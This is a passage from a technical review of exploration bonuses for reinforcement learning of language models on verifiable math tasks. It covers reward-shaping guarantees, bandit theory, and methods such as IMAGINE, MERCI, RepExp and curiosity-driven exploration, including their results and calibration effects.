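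This can still help because the agent gets the bonus immediately but needs time to learn about the deduction. However, the agent may first learn that the ends of episodes are bad, even though the goal is often there. A normalized version therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so the final deduction averages about zero.

Forbes and colleagues tested the normalized and unnormalized versions in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In the setting where the ordinary bonus interfered most with the task, agents trained with that bonus took 6.07 million steps to settle on a policy that needed 62 moves per episode. With the normalized version, they took 1.26 million steps and needed 51 moves. Agents with no bonus or with the unnormalized version never learned the task in this setting. In an easier setting, agents with the ordinary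 bonus learned fastest, while those with no bonus learned slowest but had the shortest episodes.

A later method by the same group, from the paper that mentions the soccer robot, lets the designer choose when to take back each bonus, such as after a fixed number of steps or at the end of the episode. A bonus taken back immediately has no effect.

The timing of the deduction doesn't matter for GRPO with one score per rollout, because GRPO uses only the sum of the bonuses and the deduction, which is always zero. Converting a novelty bonus this way and adding it to the outcome reward therefore in effect removes the bonus.

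Even game-playing agents don't always benefit from safe methods. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them in Montezuma's Revenge, and none did better than RND alone. Two of the methods take bonuses back later, and the third gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training. The paper argues that these methods are too strict, because the first two don't let the total future bonus depend on the agent's action at all, and the third ends with no bonus.

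Their alternative, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would alter which action is best. Suppose action A leads to an expected task reward of 1.0 and future bonuses of 0.1, while action B leads to a task reward of 0.8. If B's bonuses are worth 0.2, A is still better, by 1.1 to 1.0, and ADOPS leaves the bonuses unchanged. If B's bonuses are worth 0.5, B's total rises to 1.3, so ADOPS reduces its bonuses to just under 0.3. The agent can therefore keep a preference for novelty as long as it doesn't outweigh the difference in task reward.

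ADOPS did better than RND alone in Montezuma's Revenge. Its guarantee assumes that the agent knows the true value of each action, but in practice ADOPS relies on estimates from two critics. GRPO was designed to work without a critic network, so using ADOPS with it would mean adding critics.

### Upper confidence bounds and the number of answers

Most exploration guarantees come from studying bandits, simplified problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. Researchers measure performance by regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. The standard approach is to choose the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB):

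average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of choices so far and n is the number of times the learner has picked this option. Suppose that after 100 choices, option A has an average of 0.6 over 95 tries and option B has an average of 0.4 over 5 tries. Their upper bounds are 0.91 and 1.76, so the learner tries B next. If B is worse, more tries will lower its bound and the learner will return to A. The 1/√N bonus for rarely visited states comes from this method.

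Song and colleagues point out that this reasoning only partly applies to questions with a verifier. UCB returns to an option because the average from a few tries can be misleading. A verifier always scores the same answer the same way, so trying 54 again after it has been marked wrong gives no new information. A bonus of 1/√N would still add 0.71 for the second 54 and 0.5 for the fourth. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to wrong answers makes a model worse at new questions.

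They also asked whether exploration becomes easier when many chains of reasoning lead to only a few answers. In their model, which they call an outcome-based bandit, each of K options stands for a complete chain of reasoning and leads to one of m answers. The reward depends only on the answer. Because m is much smaller than K, exploration would be easier if regret depended only on m.

In the worst case, knowing that there are few possible answers doesn't help the learner find a correct chain. Suppose 10 of a million chains lead to the correct answer and they could be anywhere. The learner will need roughly 100,000 tries to find one, even if it knows that there are only 50 possible answers. In general, regret over T tries is at least proportional to the smaller of T and K/s, where K is the number of chains and s is the number of correct ones. If only one chain is correct, this lower bound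 becomes Ω(min{T, K}).

The situation changes if the learner can generalize from one chain to others with the same answer. In the strongest version of this assumption, seeing an answer once reveals every chain that leads to it, so the learner can skip them all. It then discovers all 50 answers in at most 50 tries, and regret grows no faster than

O(√(mT log T))

With 50 answers and a million tries, the regret bound is about 26,000, or 0.026 per try, ignoring the constant factor. The same bound holds even without generalization if every answer has equally many chains. Picking chains at random would then find all 50 answers in about 250 tries or fewer on average. Hard questions are usually very different, because very few of the chains a model would write lead to the correct answer.

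Real language models presumably fall in between, and Song and colleagues also analyze partial generalization. If finding a wrong answer lets the learner skip 90% of the chains that lead to it, the search in the example eventually shrinks from about 100,000 tries to about 10,000. These results give a good reason to base a bonus on final answers, but they assume generalization rather than demonstrate it. In the observed training runs, updates did carry over from one question to another, but this reduced variety.

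### Novelty is not the same as information

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask whether an agent that maximizes its bonus also learns as much as possible. They say one way of acting explores better than another if its observations could be used to reproduce everything the other would have found out, but not the other way around.

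Their main counterexample is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off the display. Playing keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with partly random labels according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both cases.

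Inspecting is clearly better exploration. An agent that inspects misses nothing, because it can imitate the display by following the known rule. An agent that plays can never be sure the alarm won't ring, however long it has been silent.

Yet a count-based bonus favors playing. The example has four possible observations, and each earns 1/√(N + 1) if the agent has seen it N times before. After inspecting, the agent sees almost only the "no signal" label, whose bonus keeps shrinking. If the alarm stays silent, 64 observations earn an average total of about 15. An agent that plays and keeps pressing one suitable button sees a greater variety of labels and earns about 23. Viteri and colleagues proved that over any period of at least 64 observations, every policy that maximizes this bonus chooses to play. A reward for surprising observations leads to the same choice.

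Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs works better, but the result depends on how the designer measures those changes. In another example, four unknown bits give 16 equally likely possibilities. One action reveals all four bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. If the reward is the total absolute change in probabilities, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 1 for each bit, or 3 in total, so the agent chooses the action that teaches it less. If the reward is information gain, measured in bits, the first action earns 4 and the second earns 3, so the agent chooses the action that reveals more.

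Viteri and colleagues proved that undiscounted total information gain always favors better exploration when there are finitely many possibilities and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability. With infinitely many possibilities, as in the alarm example, this guarantee can fail. All of these results apply to policies that maximize the bonus alone. Adding an outcome reward could change the behavior, and learning may never reach the maximum.

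For a math question, the main unknown is which answer the verifier will accept. A novelty bonus may reward ten differently worded solutions that all end in 54, but once the first has been checked, the other nine provide no further information about whether 54 is correct. A less unusual solution that ends in an untested answer would be more informative.

### How the base model limits the search

Even an ideal bonus has to work with the responses that the model can produce. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this limit with a coverage coefficient:

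C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives response y to question x, and π* is the best policy after accounting for a penalty on moving away from the base model. C is roughly the number of responses that must be sampled from the base model to find a good one. If the base model answers a question correctly once in 100,000 tries and the penalty is weak, C is about 100,000.

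Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of responses a method must generate from the number it must check for a reward. A good exploration bonus can greatly reduce the number of checks. XPO, an existing method, adds a bonus to the training objective, and the number of checks it needs doesn't depend on C. However, nobody knows how to optimize this objective efficiently, even for simple models.

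The number of responses to generate has a firmer limit. In the worst case, every method that learns by sampling from the model needs at least on the order of

min{C, exp(R / β)}

samples, where R is the highest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The second term reflects the fact that the penalty limits how much more likely any response can become. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is a factor of about 22,000.

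For mathematics with a verifier, the number of solutions generated matters more than the number checked, since checking takes almost no time compared with generating. A bonus that reduces the number of checks therefore saves little time if the policy still has to generate 100,000 solutions to find a correct one.

Foster and colleagues also found a method, SpannerSampling, that needs few checks and runs efficiently whenever coverage is good. It uses extra computation to generate responses and narrows the search with samples from the base model. They proved that methods which explore only with the policies they are training, including those that use bonuses like the one in XPO, can't match this guarantee, even with good coverage. The proof covers a simplified model, similar to a language model in which only the last layer can change. It also concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out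 that a bonus helps on typical questions.

Exploring step by step could relax the limit. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right a quarter of the time. A fully correct solution then appears about once in a million tries. If the learner could recognize a correct step and continue from there, it would need about four tries per step, or 40 in total. Foster and colleagues proved that coverage of individual tokens can replace coverage of whole responses under additional assumptions about how the value of a partial response can be represented. The learner also needs a reliable way to judge unfinished reasoning, because a PRM that approves wrong steps would misdirect the search.

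## Experiments that reward unfamiliar chains of reasoning

A bonus for unfamiliar reasoning depends on how the trainer decides whether two responses are alike. Exact repeats almost never occur, so an obvious first approach is to group similar responses, count how often each group appears, and give larger bonuses to responses from rare groups. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CDE* and found that most responses ended up in the same few groups.

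### Why counting similar responses failed

Dai and colleagues used SimHash, which starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a text. They built the embedding from the language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. They then multiplied the embedding by a random matrix and kept only the sign of each result. With 16 results, for example, every response gets a code of 16 plus and minus signs, which puts it in one of 65,536 cells. If a cell holds n responses, including the new one, the new one gets a bonus of β/√n.

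The cells were supposed to separate different ways of reasoning, but most responses fell into the same cell or neighboring ones, so the counts were of little use for identifying unusual responses. Dai and colleagues concluded that embeddings don't distinguish well between complex chains of reasoning. They stopped using counts and instead rewarded responses to which the policy assigns low probability.

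The hashing may be part of the problem. SimHash distinguishes two embeddings only by the angle between them. If the angle is 5 degrees, each of the 16 signs in the hash differs with probability 5/180, so all 16 agree 64% of the time. Embeddings of mathematical solutions probably have a lot in common, which makes the angles small. Subtracting the average embedding first would help. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in nearly the same direction, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. The SimHash recipe that Dai and colleagues give doesn't include this step, but a later method that includes it got useful results from the same kind of embedding.

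### IMAGINE: random network distillation on whole responses

RND doesn't need groups, because it measures unfamiliarity by how badly a predictor matches the output of a fixed random network. Gao and colleagues used RND in IMAGINE (called i-MENTOR in the first version), which adds a bonus to GRPO or PPO.

In a video game, RND scores every state the agent reaches. For a language model, that would mean scoring the unfinished response after every token. Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with five rollouts of 253, 416, 515, 549 and 701 tokens, which would produce 2,434 inputs for a single question. All five rollouts contain a partial response of 100 tokens, but only the longest contains one of 600. The predictor is therefore trained more often on short texts, and its error on long texts stays larger partly because few rollouts reach that length. The policy could earn a larger bonus just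 by writing more. Scoring thousands of partial responses per question also takes a lot of computation.

IMAGINE gives the two networks the question and the whole response as a single input, so the five rollouts produce only five inputs. Both networks are tiny, with layers of 16, 8 and 1 units, and add almost nothing to training time. They are separate from the language model, so they can't use what it has learned about mathematics. They may well respond more to unusual wording than to unusual ideas.

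The trainer then converts the error into a bonus:

bonus = α · (error − smallest) / (largest − smallest) · γ / (γ + n)

The smallest and largest errors are those in the current batch, and n is the number of training steps so far. With α = 0.5, errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 become 0, 0.125 and 0.5 at the start of training. This rescaling keeps the bonus from vanishing as the predictor improves. However, it also gives the least familiar response in a batch the top score even if nothing in the batch is really new.

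The last factor reduces the bonus over time. With γ = 40, it is half its original size at step 40 and 14% at step 250, when the longest runs ended. Correct responses get no bonus, because Gao and colleagues wanted to focus exploration on questions the policy gets wrong.

### Why IMAGINE adds the bonus after computing the advantage

Adding a bonus to the reward before GRPO standardizes it can make a correct answer less likely. The three rollouts for the ticket question have rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Suppose the obvious solution earns no bonus, while the solution that prices everyone as a child and the one with the faulty addition each earn 0.9. The totals are then 1, 1.9 and 0.9, with a mean of 1.27. The obvious solution is below average, so its advantage is negative even though its answer is right.

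| Rollout | Reward | Bonus | Advantage without bonus | Bonus added before standardizing | Bonus added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious solution, correct | 1 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.59 | +0.71 |
| Everyone priced as a child, correct | 1 | 0.9 | +0.71 | +1.41 | +1.61 |
| Faulty addition, wrong | 0 | 0.9 | −1.41 | −0.82 | −0.51 |

IMAGINE computes the advantage from the outcome rewards alone and adds the bonus afterwards. A bonus can then never lower an advantage.

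If only wrong answers can earn a bonus, as in IMAGINE, the danger is slightly different. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and bonuses of 0, 0.9 and 0, standardizing the totals would give the first wrong answer an advantage of +0.59. IMAGINE's settings largely prevent this. In its groups of five, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 if one answer is correct, and a lower one if more are. Since the bonus never exceeds 0.5, it can cancel the penalty but not turn it into a reward. (A small extra reward for correct formatting can create slight exceptions.)

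When all five answers are wrong, the only reward is the bonus, so training makes the less familiar wrong answers more likely. An unfamiliar wrong answer is not necessarily closer to the right one.

### How much IMAGINE improved accuracy

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 2 × (3 + 4 + 5). Countdown-4 always gives four numbers, while Countdown-34 gives three or four and is easier on average.

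| Test | GRPO | GRPO with IMAGINE | PPO | PPO with IMAGINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-4 | 38.7% | 47.4% | 33.1% | 38.1% |
| GSM8K | 80.8% | 82.5% | 80.5% | 81.7% |

The accuracies are averages over five experiments. The gain was larger on the harder task, as one would expect if the bonus helps when correct answers are rare. It was also larger with more rollouts. On Countdown-4, IMAGINE added 1.6 percentage points to GRPO's accuracy with groups of two rollouts and 8.7 points with groups of five.

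Gao and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by adding them in stages on Countdown-34. Plain GRPO scored 67.1%. RND on whole responses raised this to 69.4%, the scaling, decay and restriction to wrong answers raised it to 70.7%, and adding the bonus after computing the advantage, to prevent sign reversals, raised it to 71.3%. Each score has a reported spread of about 2 percentage points. The overall improvement is fairly convincing, but the last gain is too small to show that preventing sign reversals helped on this task.

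IMAGINE also made responses longer on average, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a sign of more complex reasoning. But they also note that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, because the model keeps trying combinations until it succeeds or runs out of space. A bonus given only to wrong answers may therefore favor longer responses indirectly, even though scoring whole responses removes the more direct bias toward length.

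### MERCI: counting with coin flips

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced MERCI, a method that estimates counts with random coin flips instead of hashing. Every time the policy reaches a state, the trainer flips a coin and records +1 or −1. A network is then trained to predict the result from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of all the flips for that state.

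After one visit this average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After four visits, positive and negative flips partly cancel, and the square is 0.25 on average. After N visits the expected square is 1/N, so squaring the network's output estimates 1/N without storing counts. MERCI flips 20 coins per visit and averages the squares to reduce noise.

The network's input is the hidden states of a second copy of the language model. Similar hidden states lead to similar outputs, so a partial solution can count as familiar even if the policy has never written those exact words. Before reinforcement learning starts, Zhang and colleagues train the network on responses from the original model so that it doesn't treat everything as new.

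### Adding up uncertainty over many tokens

Zhang and colleagues use the uncertainty Bellman equation, a rule for how uncertainty accumulates over a sequence of decisions, to go from individual tokens to a whole response. An agent may be uncertain about both the rewards and the results of its actions. In text generation, adding a token has only one possible result, so only the uncertainty about rewards remains. Zhang and colleagues assume that this uncertainty, expressed as a variance, is proportional to 1/N.

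The variances of independent quantities add, but their standard deviations don't. If each of H steps has a variance of 1, the total variance is H and the standard deviation is √H. A response of 100 steps therefore has an uncertainty of 10, and one of 400 steps has 20. Adding the standard deviations of the steps would give 100 and 400, so a bonus based on those sums would greatly exaggerate how much there is to learn from long responses.

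The bonus that MERCI actually uses departs from this theory:

B = √( (1/l) · Σ 1/N̂ )

The sum runs over the tokens that pass MERCI's filters, N̂ is the estimated count at each of those tokens, and l is the length of the response. Dividing by l keeps the bonus the same when a response is twice as long but equally unfamiliar. MERCI keeps only the theory's step of adding up variances before taking the square root, which gives more weight to the most unfamiliar tokens. For example, standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.7 have an ordinary average of 0.4, but averaging their squares and then taking the square root gives 0.5.

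The argument also depends on treating novelty as uncertainty about the reward at each token. With an outcome reward, the trainer already knows that intermediate tokens earn nothing, so all the uncertainty is about the reward for the final answer. The novelty of intermediate tokens may still help show where exploration is worthwhile, but the equation doesn't prove it.

### Which tokens earn MERCI's bonus

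MERCI's filters remove most tokens from the calculation. In mathematics, the first filter keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest bonuses in each response. The second keeps only groups of adjacent high-bonus tokens, such as three in a row. The third removes text unrelated to solving the problem, including meaningless repetition, rare characters, and Python code that the model cannot run.

The trainer standardizes the resulting bonuses within each group, sets negative values to zero and adds a fraction of the rest to the outcome advantages. The addition can raise a positive advantage by at most half and cancel at most half of a negative one. In the ticket example, suppose the three rollouts have bonuses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Only the second is above average, so its advantage rises from +0.71 to the cap of +1.06, and the others stay the same.

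The cap also has a consequence that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. When every answer in a group is wrong, each outcome advantage is zero, so the cap, which is half the advantage, is zero too. MERCI, unlike IMAGINE, therefore gives the policy nothing to learn from such a question.

### Results with MERCI

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without MERCI and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding MERCI raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO. Average pass@k, with k between 8 and 256 depending on the benchmark, rose by about two points with either method. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the GRPO-trained model solved 18 of 30 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 15 problems without MERCI. On three of the other benchmarks, pass@k fell slightly with GRPO.

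Longer training didn't produce the same improvement. When Zhang and colleagues continued plain GRPO from 120 steps to 260, average accuracy rose only to 41.0%, while average pass@k fell by about four points. The model trained with MERCI for 120 steps did better on both measures.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On Spider, a test with databases from outside the training set, adding MERCI to GRPO raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0%. However, the share of Spider questions the model could solve within 16 attempts fell from 94.6% before training to 82.9% with GRPO alone and 85.6% with MERCI added, so the bonus prevented less than a quarter of the drop.

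In mathematics experiments with GRPO, the hand-designed filter for irrelevant text mattered much more than the theoretically correct sum of variances. Removing the filter reduced average accuracy from 42.2% to 38.9%, which is worse than plain GRPO with no bonus. Adding standard deviations instead of variances reduced it only to 41.9%. Adding the uncertainty to each token's advantage, instead of to the response as a whole, gave 39.3%, also worse than plain GRPO.

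### Novelty as an unfamiliar direction

A third approach asks whether a response differs from the others in a new direction. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, call their version RepExp. It summarizes each response by averaging the hidden states of its tokens, which gives a vector h. If the earlier responses have vectors h₁, h₂ and so on, the bonus is

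hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The matrix Σ measures how much the earlier vectors cover each direction, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that makes Σ invertible even when there are no earlier responses. Classical exploration theory uses the square root, √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h), but RepExp mostly omits the root.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and nine earlier responses all have the vector (1, 0). Then Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1.

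| New response | Bonus hᵀΣ⁻¹h | With square root |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the familiar direction | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly new | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| (0, 1), completely new | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After N responses in one direction, another response in that direction earns a bonus of 1/(N + 1), or 1/√(N + 1) if the method takes the square root. This is almost the same as the usual count-based bonus, but it also works for vectors that only partly overlap. Researchers call it an elliptical bonus because the points with a bonus of 1 form an ellipse that is long in familiar directions and narrow in new ones.

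Dai and colleagues avoided this kind of bonus because inverting the matrix takes too much computation when embeddings contain thousands of numbers. Tuyls and colleagues first use a random projection to compress the vectors to 512 numbers at test time and 32 to 128 in training. They also subtract the average vector, which removes what the responses have in common.

### Choosing among finished responses

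Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without training. For each question, a model generated thousands of candidate responses, 6,400 on most tests. RepExp picked the first at random, then repeatedly added the response with the highest bonus, measured against those it had already picked. The verifier checked the selected responses, and the researchers counted how many checks it took to find a correct one.

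For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp was over 50% more efficient than picking at random on GSM8K, MATH, a programming benchmark and a puzzle similar to Countdown. It helped most on hard questions and with strong models. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, presumably because their hidden states are less informative.

This experiment tests the measure of novelty separately from the rest of training. It gives good evidence that a capable model's hidden states can help distinguish different solutions. However, RepExp reduces only the number of checks, since the model still has to generate the full pool. Tuyls and colleagues expect this to be useful where checking is costly, as in protein design, which requires laboratory work to check a candidate. In a test that used software predictions instead of laboratory work, RepExp needed an average of 6.7 checks to find a plausible protein, compared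 with 240.3 for random selection.

Generating varied text in the first place is harder. Tuyls and colleagues also tried adjusting the probability of each next token by the square-root version of its bonus. On the 200 hardest solvable MATH questions, this solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling until roughly 500 to 600 attempts, and more after that.

### Training with RepExp

During training, RepExp compares each rollout with the group of eight that the policy has just generated for the same question, and adds 0.01 times the bonus to the outcome reward. It starts afresh with each batch, so it keeps no record of earlier rollouts. It gives no bonus when all eight answers are wrong, because Tuyls and colleagues found that giving one in that case hurt performance.

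The bonus itself is at most 1, so it adds at most 0.01 to a reward. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation of the outcome rewards is at least 0.33, and the bonus changes the advantages by at most about 0.03. But when all eight answers are correct, their rewards differ only by the bonuses, and GRPO's standardization makes the effect of the bonuses as large as that of an ordinary reward.

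Suppose all three solutions in a group answer the ticket question correctly, two in the obvious way and one by pricing everyone as a child. If the vectors, after subtracting the average, are −1, −1 and 2 along a single direction and λ is 1, the bonuses are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.57. After standardizing, the unusual solution has an advantage of +1.41 and the obvious ones have −0.71. IMAGINE avoids this sign reversal, but it may be useful here because it makes the policy vary its solutions to questions it can already answer. The research on overtraining found that continued training does the most damage on these questions.

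Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and measured pass@k up to 256 on MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2024. Plain GRPO did better than the original model with few attempts but worse with many. RepExp matched or exceeded the original model with many attempts, with a small loss in performance when k was low. On AIME 2024, it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as GRPO did in 256.

Tuyls and colleagues also compared RepExp with Unlikeliness, which gives larger rewards for correct responses that have low probability under the policy. On AIME 2024, Unlikeliness was slightly better up to about 64 attempts and RepExp was better beyond that. The AIME scores of all the trained models are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected and tested the best checkpoint on the same 30 questions.

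The original model also assigned lower probability to RepExp's responses than to its own or GRPO's. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign that training did more than sharpen existing behavior. Low probability alone is weak evidence, since clumsy text is improbable too, but the improvement in pass@k makes it more persuasive. Each training step took about 37% longer than with GRPO, because the trainer had to run the original model on every response to get its hidden states.

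### What each method treats as new

The gains from the three methods aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different models and training data. The methods also measure different things.

| Method | What it examines | What it compares this with | When every answer in a group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | The whole response, through a small separate network | Responses from earlier in training | Pays a bonus |
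| MERCI | Hidden states at selected tokens | Partial responses from earlier in training | Has no effect |
| RepExp | The average hidden state of the response | Other current responses to the same question | Pays no bonus |

If the policy has alternated between two solutions to the ticket problem for hundreds of steps, IMAGINE and MERCI should treat both as familiar, but RepExp will still reward whichever is less common in the current group. RepExp is therefore suited to keeping several approaches in use, but it doesn't particularly encourage the policy to find a third.

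Averaging over a whole response can also hide a short but important idea. An unusual step that takes up 20 tokens of a 400-token solution contributes only 5% of RepExp's average. MERCI's filters can pick out such a step. When Zhang and colleagues examined the tokens with the highest bonuses, they found new lines of reasoning, but also specialized mathematical terms and Python code.

Later methods combine these ideas differently. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, apply RND to the language model's hidden states, so the measure reflects both earlier training and what the model knows. They give the bonus only to correct responses, because giving it to all responses made training unstable. *ExTra* (2026) uses the distance between sentence embeddings, which requires no additional training.

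*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) scores novelty with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Because the copy doesn't change, a correct solution that the original model would rarely have written can keep earning a bonus long after the policy has begun to produce it routinely.

None of these measures distinguishes a new idea from a strange way of writing. RepExp improved on random selection with several sampling methods, but not at a high temperature. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that the high-temperature responses were less coherent, and that incoherent text looks novel in the hidden states without being more likely to contain the right answer.

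## Experiments that reward the model's own uncertainty

A policy already gives a probability to every token it writes, so a trainer can measure uncertainty without embeddings or a separate novelty network. Dai and colleagues turned to these probabilities after their attempt to count similar responses failed. Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), includes two bonuses, one based on the policy's probabilities and one on disagreement among several critics. Other researchers also report gains from rewarding models for confidence instead.

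### The perplexity bonus

The first bonus is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a response:

B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(oₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens and π(oₜ) is the probability the policy assigned to token oₜ when generating it. The exponential of B is the perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is for a model. B would be 0.11 if the policy assigned every token a probability of 90%, and 0.51 if it assigned every token 60%.

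Improbable text is often just bad text, so the trainer caps the bonus at a fraction of the outcome reward r:

total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α·B)

The constant α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that can fall during training. The experiments used α = 1 and κ = 3. In their analysis, Dai and colleagues give a wrong answer a reward of −1 rather than 0, so with ω = 1 the cap is 0.33 for both right and wrong answers.

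| Response | Outcome reward | B | Bonus after the cap | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct, unfamiliar | 1 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, familiar | −1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Wrong, unfamiliar | −1 | 0.51 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

A cap on the bonus keeps the reward for a wrong answer from becoming positive. If wrong answers earned 0, their cap would also be 0, and only correct answers could receive a bonus.

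The cap limits the reward but not the advantage. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, so three wrong answers with total rewards of −0.89, −0.89 and −0.67 get advantages of −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. Training then makes the least familiar wrong answer more likely, as it does with IMAGINE.

Dai and colleagues proved a theorem about how the bonus changes probabilities. They assume rewards of 1 and −1, a cap that preserves those signs, and an idealized update that maximizes the total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The new policy is then

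π_new(o) = π_old(o) · exp(η · total reward) / Z

where η is the step size and Z is the same for every response to the question. Among correct responses, those with higher perplexity gain more in relative terms, and among wrong responses, those with lower perplexity lose more. With η = 1, the unfamiliar correct response in the table gains about 25% relative to the familiar one. Two responses that both reach the cap are treated alike.

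This follows almost directly from the definition of the reward. The theorem doesn't show that the policy will find more correct answers, and GRPO's actual updates only approximate the idealized one.

### Disagreement among critics

The second bonus works with PPO. CDE gives PPO's critic several outputs, called heads, that share one language model and each predict the reward. Each head can learn from a different random part of the rollouts. The heads' predictions should differ more where the policy has little experience, so CDE uses their standard deviation as the bonus.

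If four heads predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.14. The trainer multiplies it by 0.5 and adds the result to the token's advantage as a bonus. The bonus is capped at a third of the advantage's size, so it can't reverse the advantage's sign.

A second theorem connects this disagreement to counting. It assumes a linear Markov decision process, a simplified task in which rewards and transitions between states are linear functions of known features. It also assumes that the heads are linear, that their prediction errors are independent and average zero, and that the data cover every direction in the feature space. With enough data and heads, the disagreement approaches

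σ · √((1 − ζ)/ζ) · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

Here σ is the size of the errors and ζ is the share of the data that each head receives. The last factor is the square root of RepExp's elliptical bonus, with Λ in place of Σ and φ describing the current state and action. It therefore shrinks with repetition, much like a count-based bonus.

If ζ = 1, every head receives the same data and the formula predicts no disagreement. Yet the main experiment with four heads used ζ = 1 and scored 48.5%, about the same as the 48.4% with ζ = 0.5. Real heads can disagree for other reasons, such as different random starting weights, but the theorem doesn't cover those. The training runs provide better evidence. Disagreement fell steadily during training and was lower on training questions than on two other datasets, which is how a count-based bonus would behave.

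### Results with Curiosity-Driven Exploration

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps on DAPO's questions and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2% |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus, removed partway through | 50.6% |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus, never reduced | 48.2% |
| PPO | 46.5% |
| PPO with perplexity bonus | 47.7% |
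| PPO with 2 heads | 46.6% |
| PPO with 4 heads | 48.5% |
| PPO with 16 heads | 48.6% |

The perplexity bonus also raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. Accuracy rose more slowly than with plain GRPO at first, then overtook it, as one would expect if exploration lowers accuracy early in training. The gains are modest, though, and the tables don't show how much results varied across repeated runs. Some results are also irregular. Pass@16 on AIME 2025 was 45.5% with four heads but 37.1% with eight.

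The schedule for the perplexity bonus mattered as much as the bonus itself. Reducing its weight gradually gave averages of 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the curve, while keeping it high and then removing it abruptly gave 50.6%. With a permanent bonus, entropy kept fluctuating, and pass@16 was lower than with plain GRPO on all three benchmarks where it was measured. A bonus meant to preserve variety can therefore leave the policy solving fewer problems in repeated attempts. The critic bonus needed no schedule in these experiments because it shrinks as the heads come to agree.

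### Calibration collapse

A model's confidence is useful if it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Early in the GRPO run, correct responses had lower perplexity than incorrect ones. As training went on, this gap shrank and then disappeared, which Dai and colleagues call calibration collapse. With the perplexity bonus, the gap persisted throughout training.

GRPO gives every wrong answer in a group the same penalty, however confident the policy was. The perplexity bonus reduces the penalty for uncertain mistakes more than for confident ones, which is a plausible reason for the difference.

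Other researchers have found that GRPO makes confidence less reliable. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. During GRPO training, the AUC fell progressively as accuracy improved. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

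Part of the problem may exist before training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled answers to classification questions from base models and found that nearly all had a probability close to 1, whether right or wrong. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples, so it had almost no cautious answers to reinforce.

The evidence that GRPO damages calibration is fairly strong, but the evidence that a perplexity bonus prevents the damage is limited to one model. That evidence also consists only of average perplexities, and two groups of answers can have different averages but still overlap too much to be told apart by confidence. The training method in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* also prevented the decline, without a novelty bonus and with accuracy equal to or better than GRPO's.

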